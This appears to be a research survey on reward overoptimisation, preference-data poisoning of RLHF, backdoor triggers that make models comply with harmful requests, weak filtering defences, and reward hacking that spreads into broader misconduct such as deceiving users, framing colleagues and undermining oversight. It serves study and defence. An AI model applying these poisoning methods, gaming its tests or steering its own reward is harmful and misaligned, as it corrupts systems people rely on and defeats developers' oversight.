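Measuring the gap between a learned reward and the true one requires the true reward throughout training, and asking people that often is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores count as the truth by definition. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those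 labels, then optimised for a proxy's score while tracking the gold score. This measures the gap between proxy and gold precisely, but it can't reveal errors in the gold model's predictions of what people prefer.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the curves

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

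where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy isn't trained further: it produces $n$ answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. That curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A KL penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving as far, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

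Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true reward, the true reward keeps rising, by half as much as the proxy. The fall they observed in the true reward must therefore come from a different kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the training data.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that a reward model that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will be more accurate on some answers than on others, depending on its training data. The model that best fits the original policy's answers is generally not the best one for a later policy's answers. Even unlimited labels on the original answers would not fix this.

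To keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, Ackermann and colleagues retrain it on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task judged by a gold reward model, this method raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 63% to 74%. Reweighting may account for little of that gain, because they raised each weight to the power 0.001 to keep the weights stable, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.014. They also moved the reference point of the KL penalty to the most recent policy. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 60% to 68%, and the full method reached 72%. There is stronger evidence that the reward model loses accuracy as the policy moves. This happened in a two-dimensional toy problem, where reweighting with unshrunk weights restored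 the accuracy.

All these experiments used unpoisoned labels. Reweighting could do harm if the labels were poisoned, because a policy trained on the corrupted reward gives the promoted answers more often, and their false labels would then get more weight.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. These methods therefore still over-optimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model.

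Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL divergence, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

in a simplified model where the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. The distance that a policy can usefully move thus grows only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by just 40%.

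Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak gold reward, but plain $\log M$ did almost as well and was slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the formula still needs testing in reinforcement learning.

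In the noisy condition, random choice under the Bradley-Terry model changed 33.6% of the labels, yet the reward still grew with the data much as it did without the noise. Such noise mostly affects close comparisons and has no consistent direction, so more data averages it out. An attacker's flips push in one direction, so collecting more data from the corrupted source wouldn't average them out.

### New feedback on a changed policy

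A natural way to counter drift is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this process for four rounds, using a gold reward model to label the comparisons. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains diminished after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

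It worked best to train each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and to restart the policy from the original model in every round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, early damage persisted. That policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth, despite new and honest labels. The likely reason is that its answers had become too uniform for later training to find better ones. If a poisoned reward caused the early damage, replacing the reward model alone might not repair the policy either. Under attack, training on all past comparisons would also mean training on every poisoned one.

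Feedback loops don't always magnify a bias. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeatedly training a new model to imitate the previous one's outputs typically did not amplify the previous model's traits, because each copy was imperfect. Continued DPO could amplify them, but not when each cycle restarted from the initial model. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting helps.

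Users can also shape a model by choosing which of its outputs go into the next training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) examines what happens when some of those choices are malicious. In its analysis, the model can still come to match genuine preferences if the attackers' preferences are positively correlated with the true reward. The risk arises when the correlation is negative.

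The loop becomes less predictable when more of its parts can change. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies several models that learn from one another's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) notes that such systems can weaken or reverse the effect of even honest selection. It also lets users' preferences change along with the model, which removes the fixed standard against which the other studies measure drift.

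### Why watching training helps an attacker

Each new round of feedback shows annotators and users what the current policy produces. Honest annotators can use this to correct errors, and an attacker can use it to choose the next corruption. A dynamic adversary can always do at least as well as a fixed one, because it can ignore what it sees and follow the fixed adversary's plan. It can do better because, in the logit equation, the push on an answer is proportional to the answer's current probability. The same false reward therefore has little effect while the answer is rare and much more once it is common. A dynamic adversary can wait until the answer is common, or first promote a common answer with similar features.

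*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) quantifies this advantage for a simple learner that keeps a table of the expected future reward of every action in every situation. The learner usually takes the action with the highest expected future reward and occasionally a random one. The attacker can change each reward by a limited amount and wants the learner to take specific actions in target situations.

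A fixed attack sets the altered reward for each situation and action in advance, so it depends on the learner to try them all. With random exploration, the number of steps this takes can grow exponentially with the number of situations. The adaptive attack chooses rewards based on the learner's table. It uses them to guide the learner to one target situation, teach the chosen action there, and move on to the next without undoing what was already taught. The number of steps then grows only polynomially with the number of situations.

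That speed requires a larger limit on each change in reward, and few target situations. With two actions and a 10% rate of random exploration, each further target multiplies the main term of the time bound by 20. The comparison is also incomplete, because the exponential figure is an upper limit on the time of one particular fixed attack and doesn't prove that every fixed attack is slow. Zhang and colleagues do report that exploration takes exponential time in their example, a chain of situations in which the learner can only step left or right.

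Suppose the best action in every situation is better than the second-best by a clear margin. Then every attack, including adaptive ones, eventually fails if each change in reward stays below a certain limit. With a margin of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 on later rewards, that limit is 0.05.

Language models have no such table, so these rates don't carry over to them, but the attacker's problem has the same structure. Bose and colleagues describe it as a decision process in which the state is the model's current parameters and each action adds a poisoned data point. The best point to inject depends on what the model has learned so far, which is the premise of their certificates against dynamic adversaries.

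### When the learner steers its own reward

The learner itself can also influence the feedback. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. Their example is a child choosing a career by asking one parent for advice. Becoming a banker would earn the child a reward of 10 if banking is the right goal, and becoming a doctor would earn 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the larger reward by asking the mother. The child has then picked the easier goal without learning which career is right.

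Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable. For a policy $\pi$, consider the average reward function that the agent will end up with,

$$\sum_{h} P(h\mid\pi)\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]$$

where $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations and $R$ is the reward function learned from it. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy, whatever has already happened. An agent that maximises reward under a riggable process may even choose actions that are certain to earn less under every candidate reward function, just to steer the learning towards an easier one.

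An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions for the two colours so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the rewarded one, so the average reward function hasn't changed. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so an agent that maximises reward would make the swap.

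A stronger condition rules this out. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment alone determine the correct reward function and the agent's observations only reveal those facts. In the career example, this holds if the parents are certain to agree, because the agent gets the same answer from either parent. Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

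Ordinary RLHF gives the policy less incentive to influence its future feedback. The policy's answers determine what people will compare next, but within each round the reward model is fixed and the policy earns nothing for its effect on later labels. A system that updated continuously and was rewarded for its future ratings would have that incentive, and could corrupt its own feedback without an outside attacker.

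## Experiments that poison preference data and measure the result

The equations for the optimal policy and for each training step start from a reward that is already wrong. An attacker who poisons preference data controls that reward only indirectly, and Yang and colleagues point out that the effect on the policy is harder to predict than when an attacker alters numerical rewards. Researchers therefore measure the effect by training one system on the original comparisons and another with a known share of them corrupted, then comparing the two reward models, the two policies or both.

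In a 2023 experiment, changing the policy took about ten times as many false labels as corrupting the reward model. Other experiments found a smaller gap for some behaviours and a larger one for others, and the differences between these results help to explain the gap.

### The gap between the reward model and the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested whether a malicious annotator could plant a backdoor that makes a language model comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger is present. They used Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters and about 42,500 public comparisons from Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the less harmful of two answers. They corrupted between 0.5% and 10% of the comparisons, then measured how often the reward model scored the safer answer higher, which random guessing would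 do 50% of the time.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Falsifying 0.5% of the labels, 212 in total, lowered the 7B model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 73% to 42.5%. Its accuracy on prompts without the trigger didn't fall at any poisoning rate tested.

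Rando and Tramèr then trained policies against the 7B reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that was standard in RLHF at the time. They gave each policy 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a reward model trained on clean data. After one pass over the training prompts, policies trained at poisoning rates up to 4% showed no clear backdoor. At 5%, the trigger made both the 7B and the 13B policies give harmful answers, and the effect was stronger at 10%.

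The tenfold difference depends partly on how the reward model is measured. At an accuracy of 42.5%, the reward model scores the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of pairs, which is not far from guessing. At a poisoning rate of 5%, it does so in 72% of pairs, about as often as the clean model scored the safe answer higher. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, and Rando and Tramèr found that gaps in favour of the harmful answer widened as the poisoning rate rose. Since the optimal policy depends exponentially on differences in score, it should change at a higher poisoning rate than the ranking does. Even so, the 7B reward model's accuracy fell by only two points between poisoning rates of 4% and 5%, where the backdoor appeared in the policy.

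In policies trained with reinforcement learning at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the backdoor also produced harmful answers on topics absent from the poisoned data. Fine-tuning a model on the same data without reinforcement learning did not create a backdoor that worked on new prompts.

The policies kept their average harmlessness score on prompts without the trigger, but that is weak evidence that they stayed useful. In the published samples, the policies trained at 10% answer several ordinary prompts with only an ellipsis, which is harmless but unhelpful.

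### Behaviours that change at lower rates

The gap nearly disappeared in another early experiment, in which Wu and colleagues used LLaMA-7B, an older model, and 30,000 safety comparisons to try to promote one particular answer. Flipping 0.3% of the labels made the reward model favour that answer almost every time. They then trained policies on poisoned rewards. These policies chose the promoted answer 93% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%, 93.5% at 3% and 99% at 5%, compared with less than 1% of the time without an attack.

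These numbers come from a single run, and the two tests used different targets. For the reward model, Wu and colleagues promoted the answer that the clean model scored lowest. For the policy, they picked an answer at random, which was probably easier to promote. Still, a poisoning rate of 1% had a far larger effect here than in the backdoor experiment. Wu and colleagues attribute the reward model's vulnerability to the many comparisons in the data that contain identical answers. Three hundred flipped labels can therefore all target the same answer or close copies of it, while the 425 false labels, 1% of Anthropic's comparisons, were spread across every kind of harmful request.

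Outside language models, the share of labels an attacker needed to flip varied widely. Wu and colleagues also poisoned reward models for simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, and measured how often the outcome the attack promoted beat others. For recommendations, flipping 1% of the labels succeeded 60–70% of the time. In two of the three robot tasks, even flipping 10% succeeded only a little over half the time.

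In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make a model's answers longer, which would raise costs for customers who pay by the token. They flipped the preferred answer in 5% of a set of 330,000 safety comparisons and trained LLaMA-7B with PPO. The resulting model gave longer answers than a model trained on clean data for 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When the researchers instead picked the flips at random from comparisons where the shorter answer had been preferred, answers were longer for only 57% of prompts. Flipping 1% of the comparisons did not lengthen answers with either method, and the more effective method needed at least 3%.

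In this experiment, a modest change in the reward model accompanied a large change in the policy, whose answers became a third longer. The clean reward model scored the longer of two answers higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and the poisoned one did so in 50.2%. By that measure, the poisoned model had stopped preferring short answers but had not begun to favour long ones. Its accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. A ranking test can therefore show almost no damage to a reward model even when the policy trained on it writes much longer answers.

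Wang and colleagues also found that a more thoroughly poisoned reward model can produce a less affected policy. They trained three reward models for one, two and three passes over the data. The one trained for a single pass preferred long answers most often, but its policy gave the shortest answers of the three. Poisoning lengthened answers similarly with a 13B model and with Anthropic's comparisons. With OPT-6.7B, a weaker model, the poisoned policy gave the longer answer only half the time. In a separate test with the same poisoning rate, exclamation marks appeared in 76% of the poisoned policy's answers and 2% of the clean policy's.

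### Noise tolerance, exploration and the number of updates

Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it already has to cope with annotators who often disagree. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the first stage of RLHF, training the reward model. They trained reward models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons and scored them on RewardBench, a public test for reward models. With 5% of the labels flipped at random, the smaller model's safety score was 92.8, against 92.3 with clean data. When they instead flipped the same number of labels on the comparisons that mattered most for safety, the score fell to 71.8, while the score on ordinary chat did not fall. Flipping only 0.5% of the labels in this targeted way, or about 500, reduced the safety score to 83.1.

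Reward models thus tolerate random flips well and targeted flips badly. Noise tolerance is a poor explanation for the gap between the reward modelling and reinforcement learning stages. Rando and Tramèr's reward models learned the false labels even at poisoning rates that left the policy unchanged, and the reinforcement learning stage receives only scores, which don't show disagreement among annotators. Noise tolerance might make the wrong scores smaller, but that is a different explanation, and none of these studies varied the size of the scores alone.

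There is better evidence for the role of exploration, meaning that the policy must produce an answer before training can reward it. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested this on two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They poisoned 2% of the training comparisons so that prompts about a certain subject would produce an unrequested feature, such as blood in pictures of traffic accidents or baldness in pictures of chief executives. Before the attack, they recorded how often each generator produced the feature.

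There were six such goals. On average, the features appeared in 7% of pictures from the clean generators and 67% after GRPO against a poisoned reward model. The only failure was in training Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw cats in a flat anime style. The reward models preferred that style in about 90% of test pairs, but it appeared in only 2% of the poisoned generator's pictures. The clean generator had drawn no such cats in 256 attempts. Clean SDXL drew them 4% of the time, and poisoning raised that to 53%.

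A small starting probability was enough for the other goals. One feature appeared in 1.6% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures before the attack and in 68% afterwards. The GRPO runs compared four pictures at a time, so at first only about 6% of the groups would have contained the feature. Duan and colleagues offer exploration as a plausible explanation, not a proven one. The true rate for anime cats could still have been about 1%, even with no hits in 256 attempts. The poisoned reward also gave this style a smaller advantage than it gave most other features, though the same goal succeeded on SDXL.

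Exploration also fits the language-model results. A policy can easily drift towards slightly longer answers, because some of its answers to any prompt are longer than others. A model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests may rarely comply with one, so a reward for complying has far fewer answers to reinforce.

The number of updates also matters. Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the reward model's prompts for reinforcement learning, so the trigger appears in one training prompt in 200 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and one in 20 at 5%. Raising the rate therefore makes the reward model's errors worse and trains the policy on more of the prompts where they occur. At a rate of 3%, the backdoor appeared after two passes of training but not after a single pass. Wang and colleagues likewise found that further passes of PPO made answers longer.

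Two passes at 3% contain about 2,550 prompts with the trigger, more than the 2,130 in one pass at 5%, yet they produced a weaker backdoor, so the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the rate matters more than the total. The higher rate causes larger errors in the reward and leaves fewer ordinary prompts pushing the shared weights the other way. An attack limited to requests about a single topic also succeeded at 3% with one pass, but the backdoor worked poorly on other topics.

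### Poisoning more than one training stage

If the policy's starting behaviour limits the attack, an attacker who can also influence that behaviour should do better. Sanderson and colleagues tested this in 2026 on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They poisoned the refusal examples used for fine-tuning, the preference pairs used for the reward model, or both, and then counted how often the trained model complied with harmful requests containing the trigger.

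Poisoning only the fine-tuning stage, with 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) corrupted, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. Clean PPO or clean DPO afterwards reduced this to almost zero. Duan and colleagues found that clean reinforcement learning similarly weakened an earlier attack on an image generator. Poisoning only the reward model also failed, even with 5% of the preference pairs corrupted.

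The combined attack succeeded on the larger models. On Llama-3 8B, corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples (about 22) and 5% of the preference pairs was enough to make answers with the trigger clearly more harmful. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training had disabled the first backdoor without removing it. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, resisted the combined attack even with 10% of the preference pairs corrupted. So a smaller model can be safer, although Rando and Tramèr found no difference between 7B and 13B models.

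This experiment comes close to a direct test of exploration, because it holds the poisoned reward fixed and changes the starting policy. It doesn't fully isolate exploration, because poisoned fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and also ties them to the trigger, and either change could help the later attack.

Poisoning only the reward model failed, which appears to conflict with the 2023 finding that a 5% poisoning rate was enough. In most of the 2023 runs, the poisoned data was also used for fine-tuning, although Rando and Tramèr state in a footnote that their attack works with clean fine-tuning data too. Sanderson and colleagues used different models and trained them to refuse with thousands of dedicated examples, which would make harmful answers rarer at the start. Their 5% rate was also the same as the earlier threshold, so a small difference in setup could account for the opposite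 result.

DPO needed fewer false labels than PPO. With clean fine-tuning data, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs made Qwen3 1.7B comply with 93% of harmful requests containing the trigger, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. Exploration could explain this as well, because DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair even if the policy would never have produced it. But the comparison is confounded, because Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the same false preference move the policy further.

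Duan and colleagues ran DPO and GRPO on the same poisoned comparisons. The unrequested features appeared in 73% of pictures after DPO and 67% after GRPO, and DPO's figure was higher in eight of the twelve combinations of goal and generator. Even for the anime cats, DPO reached 16%, against 2% with GRPO. The researchers argue that in GRPO the poisoned reward model amplifies the attack, since it rewards the same feature in every round. The DPO results show that an attack can do just as well without this repeated reward.

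A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) corrupted 10% of the pairs in a DPO run so that a trigger would make the model express unrequested negative opinions about AI. Models can learn to give the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the paired alternative, but this transferred only partly to what they wrote on new prompts. A model writing freely can choose any answer, not just the two in a comparison, and many other answers may be more probable than both.

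The experiment adapted its pipeline from *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark that corrupts the preference stage but leaves fine-tuning clean. This design isolates the effect of false preferences and lets researchers compare models and poisoning rates, but it cannot detect an attack that depends on two stages.

Sanderson and colleagues found that the effects of attacks on fine-tuning and DPO add up. Corrupting 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs made the model comply with every harmful request that contained the trigger. They compare this with using a "total budget" of 1.5% on DPO alone, but the 0.5% and 1% are shares of datasets of very different sizes. If DPO used all 42,500 pairs, the split attack corrupted about 450 items and the DPO-only attack about 640, a larger difference than the percentages suggest.

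The danger from two attackers who don't know of each other is less clear. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger at each stage, poisoning the reward model had almost no effect on Llama-3 8B, and the fine-tuning trigger had none after PPO. With DPO, both triggers kept some effect, but together they did little more than the DPO trigger alone. The strong results for PPO required the same trigger at both stages, which in practice takes one attacker or two who coordinate.

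Many developers run DPO before reinforcement learning. A clean DPO stage largely removed the backdoor planted during fine-tuning before a poisoned reward model could revive it, but a backdoor planted during DPO lasted into the PPO stage.

### Filtering out suspect data

A simple defence is to remove the comparisons that look most suspicious and train again. Wang and colleagues tried this against their attack on answer length. They discarded the 5% of comparisons with the highest training loss, where the label disagreed most with the reward model's scores.

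| | Clean data | 5% poisoned | Poisoned, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | – | 73.1% | 65.3% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

Filtering partly reversed the increase in length, but harmful answers became more common than under the attack alone. The reward model's accuracy on safety returned to the level of the clean model, so a developer who checked only the reward model would have concluded that filtering had worked.

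Wang and colleagues do not explain the increase. The filter may have discarded honest labels that the policy needed. A filter based on loss first removes the labels that the reward model predicts worst, so it can remove an honest label on an unusual harmful answer before a false label on a close comparison. The table gives single values, so some of the difference could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

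Other defences did little better against the attack that promotes one answer. Wu and colleagues tried removing statistical outliers, removing comparisons with a high loss, and randomising the labels. None of these had a significant effect on the language model's reward, even though the attack flipped only 0.3% of the labels. Randomising labels helped more with product recommendations, where it cut the success rate from 100% to about 60% for a promotion attack that flipped 10% of the labels.

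Duan and colleagues ran six detectors on their poisoned image comparisons. If a developer accepts losing 5% of the clean comparisons, the best detector catches 24% of the poisoned ones. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons with 200 poisoned, it would remove 48 poisoned comparisons and 490 clean ones, lowering the poisoning rate only from 2% to 1.6%. When they varied the poisoning rate for one goal, the shift in the reward model's scores had already reached its maximum at 1.5%.

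Asking people to check the comparisons would not have helped much either, because this attack corrupts the images while keeping the labels honest. When annotators who did not know about the attack judged 120 of the poisoned pairs, they gave the label the attacker wanted 92% of the time and flagged fewer than 1% of the pairs as odd.

Filtering the finished generator's pictures worked only against features the filter was designed to detect. One safety filter reduced the share of prompts that led to a visible bloody picture from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three quarters of all pictures. Neither of the two filters tested had much effect on baldness, eyeglasses or the other harmless features, which safety filters are not designed to block.

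The most encouraging result comes from data that nobody had poisoned. Shi and colleagues used the reward model's internal activity to find comparisons that seemed to work against safety. Removing the worst 4% raised the 1B model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing 4% at random raised it to 93.0. Removing 10% gave a smaller gain, probably because useful comparisons were removed too. The method can therefore find ordinary labelling errors, but an attacker who knew of it could try to flip labels that it would miss.

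Unlike some voting ensembles, none of these defences has a proven guarantee. Wang and colleagues discovered the rise in harmful answers only because they measured harmfulness as well as length. A certificate would not necessarily have prevented the problem, since a proven limit on answer length does not limit how harmful a short answer can be.

### What these designs can establish

These experiments are good evidence about cause. The researchers control the labels and keep the data and the training method otherwise the same, so a difference in behaviour must come from the corruption or from chance. Chance can't plausibly explain a jump from under 1% to 93%. Chance is a more serious concern for differences of a few points, because training language models is expensive and researchers often run each condition only once. Wu and colleagues repeated all their experiments except those on language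 models.

These designs can also show how the effect grows with the poisoning rate, but a threshold from one experiment doesn't apply to another. Changing the policy took a poisoning rate of 5% in one case and 1% or less in another, depending on the behaviour, the starting model and the length of training. Because the experiments vary the rate within a dataset of fixed size, they also don't show whether the effect depends on the share of corrupted labels or their number. For example, the 212 labels that reversed the 2023 reward model's ranking would be about a quarter of one per cent of the 82,000 preference pairs that NVIDIA used for Nemotron-Cascade.

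The language models had between 1 and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than today's largest models, and those used in the 2023 and 2024 experiments are now several generations old. Qwen3 1.7B gave different results from larger models in the same family, which shows that size can change the result but gives no reason to expect larger models to be safer.

The attackers in these experiments had favourable conditions. Wang and colleagues assumed access to the whole preference dataset. In Wu and colleagues' robot and game experiments, success fell slowly as the attacker's access to the data was reduced. Rando and Tramèr had no quality checks and assumed that one annotator both writes a prompt and ranks the answers, as in Anthropic's original collection. They note that having a second person rank the answers could make the system more robust. Searching the data for harmful prompts wouldn't expose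 their attack, because developers deliberately collect such prompts to teach refusal.

Most of the experiments also altered comparisons that people had made earlier, often between answers from other models, instead of collecting live feedback on the policy's own answers. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, came closer to live feedback by giving the attacker only an ordinary user's ability to write prompts and vote answers up or down. A single user's votes were enough to implant false facts, plausible but false financial news and a tendency to write insecure code, and the changes affected the model's answers to everyone. This attack avoids the exploration problem that limits attacks through a reward model, because the user votes on answers that the model itself has produced. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in a commercial service that screens votes or combines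 them with votes from millions of other users.

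## Faulty rewards without an attacker, in the laboratory and in released models

An attacker who supplies false labels and a programmer who misplaces a minus sign can produce the same wrong reward. Training on that reward has the same effect in both cases, because the formulas for the optimal policy and the advantage use the reward's values, not their source. Accidental faults are therefore evidence of how a corrupted reward changes behaviour, and some occurred in far larger systems than those used in the poisoning experiments.

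Accidents are a limited guide to attacks, because an attacker looks for the most damaging error that the budget allows, while an accidental error can fall anywhere. In the SAFER experiments, well-chosen false labels did great damage, while the same number of random ones did none. A harmless accident is therefore no evidence that an attack of the same size would be harmless. A harmful accident shows that a particular wrong reward is dangerous, but not that an attacker with a few hundred false labels could produce it. Some accidents also do what no annotator could, since one bug can alter every reward in a training run.

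### Cheating on tests and misbehaving elsewhere

A flawed reward can change behaviour that it never scored. In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tested for this with coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The tasks had loopholes that let a program pass its tests without solving the problem, and the model learned about them from its prompt or from synthetic documents in an earlier stage of training. Models that learned to exploit the loopholes also cooperated with malicious actors and reasoned about harmful goals. In this study and several later ones, such models also became more likely to undermine human oversight.

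Outsiders can't rerun that experiment because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) built an open version with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. An honest solution would fail these tests, but a program could pass by quitting before any test ran. As a control, they trained the same model on tasks without the loopholes. They repeated each condition five times and scored the results on ten measures of misconduct, such as deceiving users or framing a human colleague for a regulatory violation. Models that learned to cheat ended up cheating almost every time, and their misconduct scores rose as the cheating began. Scores did not rise in this way in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

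Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found a less consistent effect in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. In some runs, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they used about 70,000 synthetic documents. The table shows the prompted runs with the worst misconduct and every run in which the model learned to cheat from documents. The overall score is the average of six tests.

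| Model | Source of the loopholes | Overall misconduct | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, $\beta=0$ | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% |
| Olmo 7B, $\beta=0.02$ | Prompt | 4.3% | 18% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, $\beta=0$ | Prompt | 4.1% | 4% |
| Olmo 32B, $\beta=0$ | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% |
| Olmo 7B, first run | Documents | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | Documents | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | Documents | 6.3% | 25% |
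| Olmo 32B, second run | Documents | 5.7% | 15% |

Two runs of the same model could differ widely, and in the worst run about five sixths of the overall score came from the framing test. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misconduct when it trained on tasks without loopholes, so cheating can't explain all of its score. The largest model, GPT-OSS 120B, hardly changed when the prompt described the loopholes, and its misconduct fell when it had both the documents and the prompt. A KL penalty of 0.02 didn't stop most models from learning to cheat.

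*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), found cheating without broad misalignment. It compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family after training on the same programming tasks. One copy had a weak grader that missed tampering with the tests, and by the end of training that copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other had a stricter grader and almost never tried to cheat. Both scored 0% on questions designed to reveal malicious intent or support for crime. But the copy with the weak grader more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, while this became rarer in the other copy.

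The type of error in the reward seems to matter. In the same paper, graders that preferred inaccurate answers about health, law or car maintenance did make o3-mini broadly misaligned, with graders that preferred accurate answers as the control. Both kinds of grader gave the model only a score for each answer, and no examples of villainous behaviour to copy. The researchers conclude that general misalignment is easy to specify through training, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Such misalignment can also be easy to reverse. In a separate test, 200 harmless examples removed it from a model fine-tuned to write insecure code.

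Taylor and colleagues' *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found that learning to cheat on harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour, but their models learned from demonstrations. A demonstration conveys much more than a score, so this is weaker evidence about rewards. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* raises a related objection, because it found cheating without serious misconduct when reinforcement learning was the only training. Synthetic documents may contribute, since they raised misconduct in two of the UK institute's four models before reinforcement learning began. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Jose and Stastny found the effect in models that had never seen such documents, although those models' prompts did contain hints about the loopholes.

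### The same reward with a different prompt

Anthropic's study also found that changing the training prompt could prevent the wider misconduct even though the cheating continued. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable, and removes the statement afterwards. Jose and Stastny added the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to their training prompt. Their models still learned to cheat, but scored about the same on misconduct as models that hadn't learned to cheat.

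The reward was the same with and without the added sentence, so the reward alone doesn't determine how a model behaves outside its training tasks. The formula for $\pi^*$ covers only the policy's training prompts, so it doesn't determine that behaviour either.

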